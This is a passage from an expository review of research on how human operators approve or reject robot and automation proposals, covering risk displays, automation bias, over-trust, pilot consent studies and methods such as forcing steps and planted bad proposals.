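Augmented reality can place information over the operator's view of the robot. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) tested this with 27 people who steered a robot arm towards objects on a table. Software shared physical control of the arm by guessing which object the person wanted and blending its own commands with theirs. All participants wore a headset. One group saw no guidance, another saw a sphere around the object the software had chosen, and the third saw the sphere and a series of ghost images of the gripper along the planned path.

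People who saw both the object and the path left the controls alone for a significantly larger part of each grasp than people who saw no guidance, and they found the robot more predictable. The sphere alone had no significant effect on either measure. Before they let a robot act, people may need to see how it will do something as well as know what it intends to do.

But Brooks and Szafir measured people's willingness to give up control, which was usually the right choice because the software followed paths that an expert had demonstrated. The experiment doesn't show whether the same picture would help someone stop a bad movement. The ghostly grippers also don't show risk. Like the Valkyrie animation, they show where the arm should go if the robot's model is correct. A risk display could instead shade the whole region the arm might pass through, given its sensor errors. An operator could then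 see that the region overlaps the edge of the table.

### How people read a small probability

Even when a display states the probability clearly, an operator may not weigh it in proportion. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes how people usually depart from expected-value reasoning. They give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and they often care more about a loss than a gain of the same size.

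Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use the following formula for the weight that a person gives to a loss with probability p:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The parameter δ is between 0 and 1. At 1, the weight is the same as the probability. Take δ = 0.7 as an illustration, and suppose the display shows a 5% risk. Then 0.05^0.7 is 0.123 and 0.95^0.7 is 0.965, so:

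w(0.05) = 0.123 / (0.123 + 0.965)^(1/0.7) = 0.123 / 1.127 = 0.109

The operator treats a 5% risk as if it were about 11%. At the same δ, a 1% risk counts as 3.8% and a 7.3% risk as 13.8%. In the eruption conversation, the scientist would therefore give the 5% and 7.3% risks too much weight, but the proportional difference between them would seem smaller than it is.

Kwon and colleagues tested such a model in an online survey of 30 people. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people stopped.

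The formula can explain this. Suppose the fine for being late is $40. Accelerating costs an average of 5% of $500, or $25, so it's the cheaper choice. But if the driver weights the 5% chance of a ticket as 11%, the ticket counts as a loss of about $55, and stopping looks better.

The survey also compared two ways of showing the same risk. One version of the question gave a 5% chance, while another described 380 earlier cars that had accelerated, 19 of which had met a red light. A third gave no figure. Most people stopped in all three versions. Frequencies may be easier to understand, but here they didn't remove people's caution. (The same people answered all the versions, in a fixed order, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.)

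In another experiment, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. They could build a stable tower for a guaranteed 20 points, or an unstable one that earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, yet most of the 50 online participants chose the stable one. In the laboratory, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

Overweighting small probabilities can't easily explain this choice. With the same illustrative parameter, people would treat a 20% chance of winning as about 26%, which makes the unstable tower more attractive. They would choose the stable tower only if 105 points felt less than about four times as good as 20. Prospect theory allows for this, because each extra point can matter less than the one before.

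It's also debatable whether these people made a mistake. They gave up one point on average for certainty, and an operator who handles dangerous material might have good reasons to do the same. When Kwon and colleagues gave drivers options that were far apart in expected value, the drivers chose the better one 93% of the time. Biases of this kind probably affect choices most when two plans are nearly equal in expected value, and choosing the worse plan then loses less.

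People sometimes accept more risk to save time. Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked 82 people to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of nine trials, they chose between a 5-minute route that passed the largest number of sick people, a 20-minute route that passed the fewest, and a 10-minute route in between. On a scale from 0 for the slow, safe route to 1 for the fast, risky one, the average choice was 0.60.

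Suresh and colleagues compared these choices with three models of risk. The average deviation was about 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.2 for prospect theory. They conclude that prospect theory describes people best, but under their method it can't do worse than the others. They calculated each person's deviation from expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive behaviour, and gave prospect theory the smallest of the three. A more convincing finding is that no participant followed expected risk in all nine trials.

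Participants' answers to a questionnaire about their appetite for risk also didn't correlate with the routes they chose. A designer therefore can't easily predict how a particular operator will misread a number and adjust the display to compensate. Halving every displayed risk might help an operator who is too cautious but make another reckless. It would also miscalibrate the display, because plans shown with a 5% risk would fail 10% of the time.

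### Marking one plan as recommended

Some participants in this study wanted the robot to show a ranked list of the paths it had considered, with its reasons for choosing one. This would save an operator time, but a ranking is also a recommendation, and a wrong recommendation can be worse than no recommendation.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches and encountered ice. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that recommended an action. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong, especially with the command display.

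A pilot with a wrong status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that something is wrong. With a command display, the pilot can skip that reasoning. For a robot, "the container is close to the edge of the gripper" is like a status display, and "recommended: plan B" is like a command display.

The experiments with unmanned vehicles can't show how strong this effect is for an operator choosing between plans, because the software marked a recommended plan in every condition.

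A recommendation can also hide a value judgement, such as the decision to weight falls more heavily in the total used to rank Valkyrie's plans. The interface could instead let the operator sort the plans by collision risk, fall risk or time, so that no plan is at the top until the operator has decided what matters most.

### Is a precise number misleading?

The software for the staircase drone used rough estimates of the individual hazards to produce a figure of 71.4% for one route. An operator who sees the decimal place could reasonably take this for a measurement of the risk, accurate to within a fraction of a percent, and may see less need to look at the staircase.

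Showing only "high risk" would avoid this, but it would give the operator less to question. With a number, they can ask which hazards contribute most, compare it with the robot's record, or notice that it has doubled since yesterday. They can do none of this if both values are shown as "high". The software would still use the precise number to rank the plans, so hiding it would only prevent the operator from seeing the basis for the ranking.

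Showing a rounded number with the evidence behind it makes more sense. For the drone, the display could read "About 7 in 10, based on eight failures in ten test flights. The true figure could be 5 to 9 in 10." For the 4-hour eruption plan, "7% to 13%, depending on how the eruption time varies" would have shown the scientist that the choice of distribution mattered more than the 2.3 percentage points being negotiated.

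Ranges take longer to read, and an operator might refuse every plan with a wide range, much as the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. Thousands of simulated runs would produce a very narrow range, which could mislead because it would cover only the accidents that the simulator can represent. The display should therefore show the range alongside a list of known failures that the estimate leaves out. For Valkyrie and the stack of books, that list would include dropping the book.

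## Do people catch bad proposals or approve them by habit?

A good display helps only if the operator reads it and refuses when something is wrong. An operator may instead trust the robot too much, stop watching it, let its suggestion override their own judgement, or press "accept" without reading anything. All of these appear in the robot's log as an approved bad proposal, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

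| | What goes wrong | How an investigator could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | The operator believes the robot is more reliable than it is | Ask how many proposals in 100 are good, and compare the answer with the robot's record |
| Automation bias | The robot's suggestion pulls the operator towards a wrong answer | Give similar people the same cases with and without the suggestion |
| Complacency | The operator stops monitoring because everything seems fine | Record which camera views and readings the operator checks, and how often |
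| Rubber-stamping | The operator approves without examining the proposal | Mix known bad proposals with good ones, and compare the time per approval with the time it takes to read one |

These problems can occur separately. An operator may know that the robot is wrong one time in ten and still approve everything because a supervisor wants forty jobs done by noon. Another may read every line, see on the camera that the container's lid is loose, and still assume the robot is right. Telling operators the robot's true error rate might help the second operator, but not the first, who already knows it.

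In 2003, a US Army Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado aircraft. Breaking Defense (2017) links the system's failures that year to an "illusion of human judgment", in which a person is formally in charge but too inattentive to exercise judgment. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

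### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals and 10 of them are bad. A careful reviewer refuses 8 of the bad ones and 10 of the good ones.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Careful | 8 | 10 | 98.2% |
| Refuses 18 at random | 0.18 on average | 17.82 on average | 98.2% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% |

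The careful reviewer stops most of the bad proposals and the random one stops almost none, yet both have the same approval rate. The perfect reviewer approves more than the careful one. A manager couldn't tell from an approval rate of 98% or 99% alone which kind of reviewer they employed.

A clean accident record also doesn't show that people catch bad proposals. If 1% of proposals are bad, someone who approves 100 without looking has a 37% chance of approving no bad ones. If only one bad proposal in four causes an accident, they have a 78% chance of causing no accidents.

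To judge a reviewer, you need two rates: the share of bad proposals they refuse and the share of good proposals they refuse. Psychologists often combine the two into a measure of how well a person tells them apart:

d′ = z(share of bad proposals refused) − z(share of good proposals refused)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The random reviewer has a d′ of 0, and the careful one has a d′ of about 3.2. This measure distinguishes better judgement from a greater tendency to refuse. In the earlier invented example, the confidence label made the operator refuse more bad proposals but also more good ones, and d′ stayed at about 1.0.

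The time an operator takes to decide is weaker evidence of whether they checked the proposal. The 32-word description of the sealed container takes about eight seconds to read, so an operator who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it. But that operator may already have inspected the room on camera, and one who takes a minute may have been thinking about something else.

Operators' later accounts of what they saw are also unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation failed or gave them a chance to make a mistake. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. An operator who sincerely reports seeing the gripper close properly may only have assumed that it did.

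### Pilots who had to give consent

The experiment closest to the approval step comes from aviation. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while following instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry out these instructions and needed the pilot's consent. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

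*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two groups. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the machine carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. The robot examples below are invented.

| Conflict | In the cockpit | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another restriction on the flight | The job would take the robot into a closed area |
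| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The job is to fetch a container that is already on the bench |
| Machine does less than expected | The system carries out only part of the clearance | The robot moves the container but leaves its lid behind |
| Machine does more than expected | The system also changes something the pilot didn't mention | The robot also pushes a trolley out of its way |

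The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the machine did more than they expected.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) explains that when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude limit for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means approaching from a different direction, which makes the old limits useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to follow the old limits. Pilots often don't notice that they have been deleted.

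Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it will do. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check whether the changes they expect have happened. A pilot who asks for a new runway looks for it, finds it, and has no particular reason to look at the altitude limits. A robot operator could likewise check that the arm will reach the container and not notice what happens to the trolley.

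Olson cites a simulator study from his doctoral research in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed to catch an error still missed it. He blames the page's cluttered layout and similar-looking numbers. A log would have recorded that these pilots opened the page, so a record of clicks can't prove that an operator understood what was on the screen.

The same research found that pilots knew less about the current state of their aircraft when the system automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. They were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to work out what was wrong with the autopilot, although it was following the instruction they had approved.

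Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft were less likely to detect that the system was behaving inappropriately than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that this middle group had begun to forget their initial training but hadn't yet seen enough unusual situations to make up for it. A robot operator may therefore be most likely to miss a bad proposal some time after qualifying, when nobody is watching them closely any more.

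*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) also linked missed conflicts to trust. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, as were pilots with low trust in automation. Over-trust in the machine can't explain the automation result. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had learned less about how it behaves, so they had weaker expectations of it. The result for controllers is easier to understand, since they issued the instructions. In the approval loop, an operator might likewise approve a bad job because they trust the supervisor who ordered it.

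In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its flight computer carried out an instruction in a way the crew did not expect. The crew had accepted a sudden change to a straight-in approach, which left them short of time. They had clearance to fly directly to a point called Rozo, but when they entered "R" into the computer, it selected a radio beacon about 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to notice the turn, and the aircraft hit the terrain. The computer had no way to detect that the crew was unlikely to want a turn away from the destination.

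### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine gives no warning and the person misses a problem that other evidence would have revealed, as when a robot operator approves an unsafe plan because no hazard warning appeared. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation from the machine despite evidence against it, as when the operator approves "recommended: plan B" while the camera shows a person in the way.

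*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer. The students without it did better than those who had it.

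This comparison is stronger evidence of bias than a count of mistakes, because people make mistakes without computers too. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a similar comparison, with the same events and tasks in both conditions. It concludes that having the aid caused the omissions, rather than a general tendency to be careless. But the aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. Whether people are better off with such a system therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its errors are.

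*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* shows the effect within the same person. Participants gave an initial answer, then a final one with help from a simulated facial recognition system. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between the two answers by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. These falls are proportional, so if 80 people in 100 were right at first, a 31% fall would leave about 55. Participants had the information they needed to disagree with the system, and some had already given the right answer.

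The experiment doesn't establish that time pressure makes this worse. The difference between the conditions wasn't statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each.

Time pressure could lead an operator to approve fewer proposals overall but more of the bad ones. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searched baggage for targets, sometimes with an automated aid. Accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4. Suppose a robot operator's error rates changed by the same amounts. Out of 1,000 proposals with 10 bad ones, the operator would catch about one fewer bad proposal and refuse about 40 more good ones. The approval rate would fall by almost four points, which would make the operator look stricter.

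People can tell right automated advice from wrong to some extent. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose manoeuvres with the help of an aid called Caskade. They followed its advice in 75.3% of trials when it was right and in 56.6% when it was wrong, a statistically significant difference. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished right advice from wrong, of about 0.5.

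This is better than guessing, but it would make a poor safeguard for a reliable robot. If 10 of 1,000 proposals were bad, a reviewer with those rates would refuse about 4 of them and 245 good ones. Nearly 6 bad proposals would get through, and fewer than 2% of the refusals would be justified. Most operators would surely stop refusing so often long before the thousandth proposal, and would then catch even fewer bad ones.

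### Does watching a machine dull attention?

Complacency is a lapse of attention, so a natural way to test for it is to compare people who do a task themselves with people who watch a machine do it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews such experiments from the 1960s to 2000. In one, people handled tracking and fuel management by hand while they either looked after the engines themselves or monitored an automatic system that did. They caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they looked after the engines themselves and fewer than 40% when they monitored the system. Pilots who monitored the system caught fewer than 60%.

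Other experiments suggest the opposite. When 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility, they missed some failures on the axis they were steering by hand but none on the axis under automatic control. Gawron calls the research sparse and contradictory. One possible explanation, which she takes from the engineer William Rouse, is that doing a task by hand helps you notice failures if you can feel them and have attention to spare, but otherwise just keeps you busy.

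The operator in the approval loop can't feel a problem through the controls, but has more time to look at other evidence. The robot also prompts them for a decision before it acts, unlike an autopilot that drifts off course without warning. The prompt should get their attention at the right moment, though it doesn't show them which part of the plan to check.

Whether people catch a problem also depends heavily on how obvious it is. Gawron describes a study of autopilot failures during simulated landings. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18%) when the autopilot stopped responding, but only 5 of 216 (about 2%) when it made the aircraft drift slowly. A person reviewing a robot's plan would easily refuse one in which the arm passes through a wall, but may see nothing wrong with one that relies on a camera being four centimetres out of alignment.

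People detected fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable, which is the most worrying result for robot approval. Most laboratory studies use machines that fail often, because studying rare errors would take thousands of trials. In the unmanned vehicle experiments from the previous section, the recommended plan was wrong in three of eight missions. Participants in such a study soon learn to expect errors. An operator whose robot is wrong once in 100 proposals has much less reason to look for errors, so laboratory detection rates are probably too optimistic.

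### Approving plans for several vehicles

Operating unmanned vehicles resembles the approval loop more closely than monitoring an engine does. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found six studies in which people responded to an automated system's proposals. Some participants chose between plans for defending a base with land, air and sea vehicles, some checked drone missions against a list of constraints, and some accepted or rejected suggestions for keeping aircraft apart.

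*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared different levels of autonomy for a team of drones that identified targets. In advice mode, the system suggested a classification, but the participant still classified each target. In consent mode, the participant confirmed the system's choice before it took effect, and in veto mode the choice took effect unless the participant objected. People performed better, and reported less stress and workload, in the consent and veto modes than in the two less automated modes.

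A better score under management by consent doesn't show that people reviewed the system's choices well. Suppose the system identifies 95% of targets correctly and an unaided person identifies 80%. Someone who approves every choice without looking will score 95%, 15 points higher than the unaided person. To find out whether the person adds anything, researchers have to compare the team's score with the system's score alone.

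The participants did care about being asked. One said of veto mode, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me", and would have preferred to confirm first. This fits the airline pilots' preference for consent. The participants' comments about advice mode suggest that consent was less tiring because, with advice alone, they still had to examine every picture. Some of the reduction in fatigue may therefore have come from looking less carefully.

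Olson describes a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight planning aid that sometimes failed to account for where bad weather was heading. He argues that if a system's reasoning is too complex for a person to check, the person has formal authority over the decision but can't use it properly. A robot operator could likewise approve a risky task if they treat a low risk value as proof that the calculation covered every relevant hazard.

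### Do people trust physical robots too much?

A robot in the same room may influence people differently from software on a screen. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. Half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot directed people towards an exit they hadn't used before. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier.

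All 26 participants followed the robot, but with a sample this small, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 13%. The participants also had no clear evidence that the exit was wrong, and they may reasonably have assumed that an emergency robot knew the building better than they did.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) had a household robot make unusual requests of 40 participants, such as throwing away somebody's unopened letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot. The robot behaved correctly with some participants and made obvious errors with others. Those who saw the errors rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did as it asked. The task itself influenced people more, including whether they could undo the result.

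That gap between opinion and behaviour is a good reason to distinguish over-trust from compliance. A questionnaire would have shown that the faulty robot's users had adjusted their trust sensibly, but they acted much as they would have without that adjustment.

The main objection to both experiments is that participants presumably trusted the researchers as well as the robot. A university is unlikely to let its volunteers get burned, and someone who pours juice into a plant during an experiment may think the experimenter wants them to. We therefore can't tell from either result how much of the obedience was due to the robot.

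Booth and colleagues (2017) partly avoided this problem in *Piggybacking Robots* by approaching people who hadn't signed up for a study. Their robot stood outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in.

| Who the robot asked | Let it in |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 3 of 16 |
| Groups | 10 of 14 |
| Individuals, with the robot posing as a food delivery service | 16 of 21 |

Most people on their own refused to let the plain robot in, so this result is little evidence of a general tendency to obey machines. People were much more likely to admit a robot that had a plausible reason to be there, even though carrying biscuits in its tray doesn't show that it should enter the building. Booth and colleagues also found that people who had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb were no less likely to open the door. Seven of the eight individuals in this group opened it.

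An operator who sees "hazard: possible leak" above a proposal could recognise the danger and approve anyway, as those seven people did. But opening a door for a robot differs from approving its work. The passers-by had no responsibility for the robot, no training, and no information about its risk, whereas a nuclear operator who will have to explain a spill has better reasons to refuse.

### Operators who trust too little

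Refusing can also do harm. In the example of the 1,000 proposals, each good plan the operator refuses wastes time, and the operator may replace it with something worse. Olson predicts that pilots who can't judge whether a machine's action is acceptable will either accept it blindly or interfere when the machine is right.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested what an operator adds to a capable robot team. Wheeled or tracked robots and four-legged Spot robots searched an outdoor course for 16 hidden objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two expert operators took part in 12 controlled 30-minute missions. In half of the missions, the operators could steer the robots or tell them where to search. In the other half, they could only confirm the objects that the robots reported.

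| Course and operator | Objects found with steering | Objects found without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

The totals are 90 with steering and 79 without, out of 96. (Robinson and colleagues report 81 without steering. They seem to have included two objects that the operator classified after the time ran out, although they write that these didn't count.)

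Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on course 2, where an obstacle created a narrow gap. The autonomous robots got stuck behind the obstacle, while the operator got the other team through. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. An operator who can rescue a stuck robot is useful, but much of the time the robots did nearly as well on their own.

The operators seem to have drawn the same conclusion. They had always steered the robots through a course before watching them handle it alone, and their confidence grew. One decided to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene. Another comment describes an earlier run in a cave, when the operators lost confidence in the robots, took over, and "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware."

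This is one person's recollection of an event outside the controlled missions, so we can't use it to estimate how often such interventions go wrong. The missions had two safety-related stops when operators could steer and three when they couldn't, which doesn't suggest that steering made the robots less safe. But Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. A person who is involved in everything will also be involved in most of the failures, so it would be useful to know how many failures the same operators prevented.

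Steering also slowed approvals. The robots raised many false alarms, so the operator had to check every report before submitting it. With steering, operators took on average 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new report and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. Without steering, they took 1 minute 8 seconds to look at it and 31 seconds to submit it. Nobody had asked them to be quick, but in a real rescue the delay could matter to the survivor.

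*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* follows up an earlier study in which air traffic controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions to a conflict between aircraft when they believed the solutions came from a computer. This looks like prejudice against machines, because their own solutions should have suited them.

The follow-up also considers other explanations. Controllers may be biased against any outside advice, including a colleague's, or the display may make a familiar solution hard to recognise. They may also be inconsistent. A controller who chooses the same solution to the same problem only 80% of the time will disagree with their own earlier choice one time in five, whoever they think proposed it. To measure distrust of robots, researchers therefore need to know how often operators would refuse the same plan if it came from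 a person, and how often they would refuse it if it were their own earlier choice.

### Has anyone tested the approval loop itself?

No published experiment seems to have had a robot state the risk of a task and a person either accept it or ask for an alternative. Olson and Sarter's pilots gave consent without seeing a risk value. The vehicle operators chose between a preferred plan and a backup but couldn't ask the software to search again. The people who followed robots through smoke or let them into a dormitory had no estimate of the danger.

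Studies of the systems that include the full loop provide hardly any evidence about how people behave. Yu and colleagues tested their planner without any scientists, and Al-Hussaini and colleagues didn't measure whether their six volunteers refused dangerous plans. So there is no reliable estimate of the share of bad proposals that a robot's operator will catch, and the rule for when asking is worthwhile depends directly on that share.

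A suitable experiment would mix known bad proposals with ordinary ones and stop the robot before it carried out any bad proposal the operator approved. Researchers would need roughly 60 bad proposals to estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, or about 6,000 proposals in total if only 1% are bad. They could make bad proposals more common to save time, but operators would then have more reason to look for them. A comparison group should do the same jobs with a robot that picks the lowest-risk plan by itself, because the approval step is worth having only if it improves on that.

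The experiment would also have to follow each job to the end of the conversation. Suppose an operator has an 80% chance of refusing a bad plan each time they see it, and the planner responds to each refusal with a near-copy that has the same fault. If the judgements are independent, the operator has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of refusing three versions in a row. Counting only first answers would give a refusal rate of 80%, even though the operator would approve almost half of the bad plans by the third attempt.

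## What makes people check before they approve?

Operators may miss a bad proposal because they don't know how the robot fails, don't look at the proposal, or have nothing to compare it with. Researchers have tried remedies for each problem, mostly with pilots, students and online volunteers. Hardly any of the trials involved people who approve a robot's work.

### Training with failures

It is easy to warn people that a machine makes mistakes, but the warning may not change what they do. In the student flight experiment in *Automation*, the researchers told participants that the computer could be wrong but their gauges were always right. On six occasions, the computer recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed it 3.9 times out of six on average, and 23% followed it every time. They did this even though, on average, they underestimated the computer, guessing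 that 82% of its recommendations were right when 94% were.

Experiencing a failure seems to work better than hearing about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while the others were only told that this could happen. The first group later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

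People check a diagnostic aid's recommendations more thoroughly if they have seen rare failures of the aid in training, though their checks may still be incomplete. They probably learn to look for the kind of failure they have seen. A robot operator who trains only on dropped objects might learn to inspect the grip but still trust a risk value that is far too low. Training should therefore include a missing hazard warning, a wrong risk value, and a plan that does more than the operator asked for.

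The timing may matter too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. They report that failures affect users particularly strongly. Olson's pilots were worst at noticing inappropriate behaviour in the middle of their experience with an aircraft, so a refresher session some time after qualification would make sense.

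Twenty staged failures at two minutes each would take only 40 minutes, and nothing would break if they took place in a simulator.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can finish a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants, who had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Participants either made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, saw the suggestion only if they asked, or waited 30 seconds for it.

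| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Suggestion with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without AI. Accuracy over all questions barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that when it was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. The confidence labels had a similar trade-off.

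The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than a simple wait. Participants found the system more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked it slightly less, though this difference wasn't significant. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could easily pick the one where users catch the fewest mistakes.

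Operators also need something to base their own decision on. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people decided whether a probe should land on Mars, saw the computer's recommendation, and could then change their decision. Some also saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle beforehand, and some had to answer questions about them.

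In one phase, with 90 participants, the computer was right only 60% of the time. Participants who knew more about the conditions agreed with significantly fewer of its wrong recommendations, but even the best-informed agreed with about 40%. They also reported more effort and mental demand. The information was unusually useful here because the computer failed only in certain weather, which these participants could see.

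A more recent trial is harder to interpret. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group first looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

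The group that looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed outputs than the group that considered a changed step. But none of the groups with an extra step differed significantly from the group without one. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions even lowered the odds of accurate feedback by 55%.

That last result may be a mistake. In the raw data, the group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate, and people did worse on the tasks with errors. The model reverses both findings, which could happen if the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. In that case, looking for assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Until someone settles this, the trial is weak evidence for or against forcing steps.

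### Holding people accountable for accuracy

People tend to examine a decision more carefully if they expect to have to justify it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding operators accountable for the number of jobs they finish could easily have the opposite effect, because every refusal would count against them.

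The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report their results by whether people perceived themselves as accountable. Pilots already know that they will answer for a crash, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable. Careful people may also feel more accountable because they are careful, in which case making a careless operator feel accountable wouldn't make them careful.

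Holding operators accountable for their decisions adds no step to the approval, but it may make them refuse good plans to protect themselves. It also requires someone to know whether a decision was correct, which is hard to tell when the plan was refused.

### Planted bad proposals

One way to get people to check is to mix in proposals known to be bad. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

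A robot's software would show the operator a faulty plan, record the answer, and block the plan even if the operator approved it. This gives operators practice with a rare event, feedback on their mistakes, and a reason to expect a faulty plan on any given day. It also measures how often operators catch faulty plans, which an approval rate can't do. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct testing.

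Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and a supervisor plants another 30 bad ones. Bad proposals then make up 3.9% of the total instead of 1%. If the operator refuses 24 of the 30 planted proposals, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though the true rate could be roughly 60% to 90%. At a minute and a half per review, the planted proposals take 45 minutes to review.

Operators may learn to recognise the tests, especially if the same few faults keep appearing, and the tests would then measure how well people spot tests. More dangerously, an operator could notice a real fault, assume it is planted, and approve the plan, expecting the software to block it. Approving a plan with a planted fault should therefore have the same consequences for the operator as approving one with a real fault, apart from the accident. No robot trial seems to have measured whether planting faults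 improves detection.

### Warnings when trust exceeds reliability

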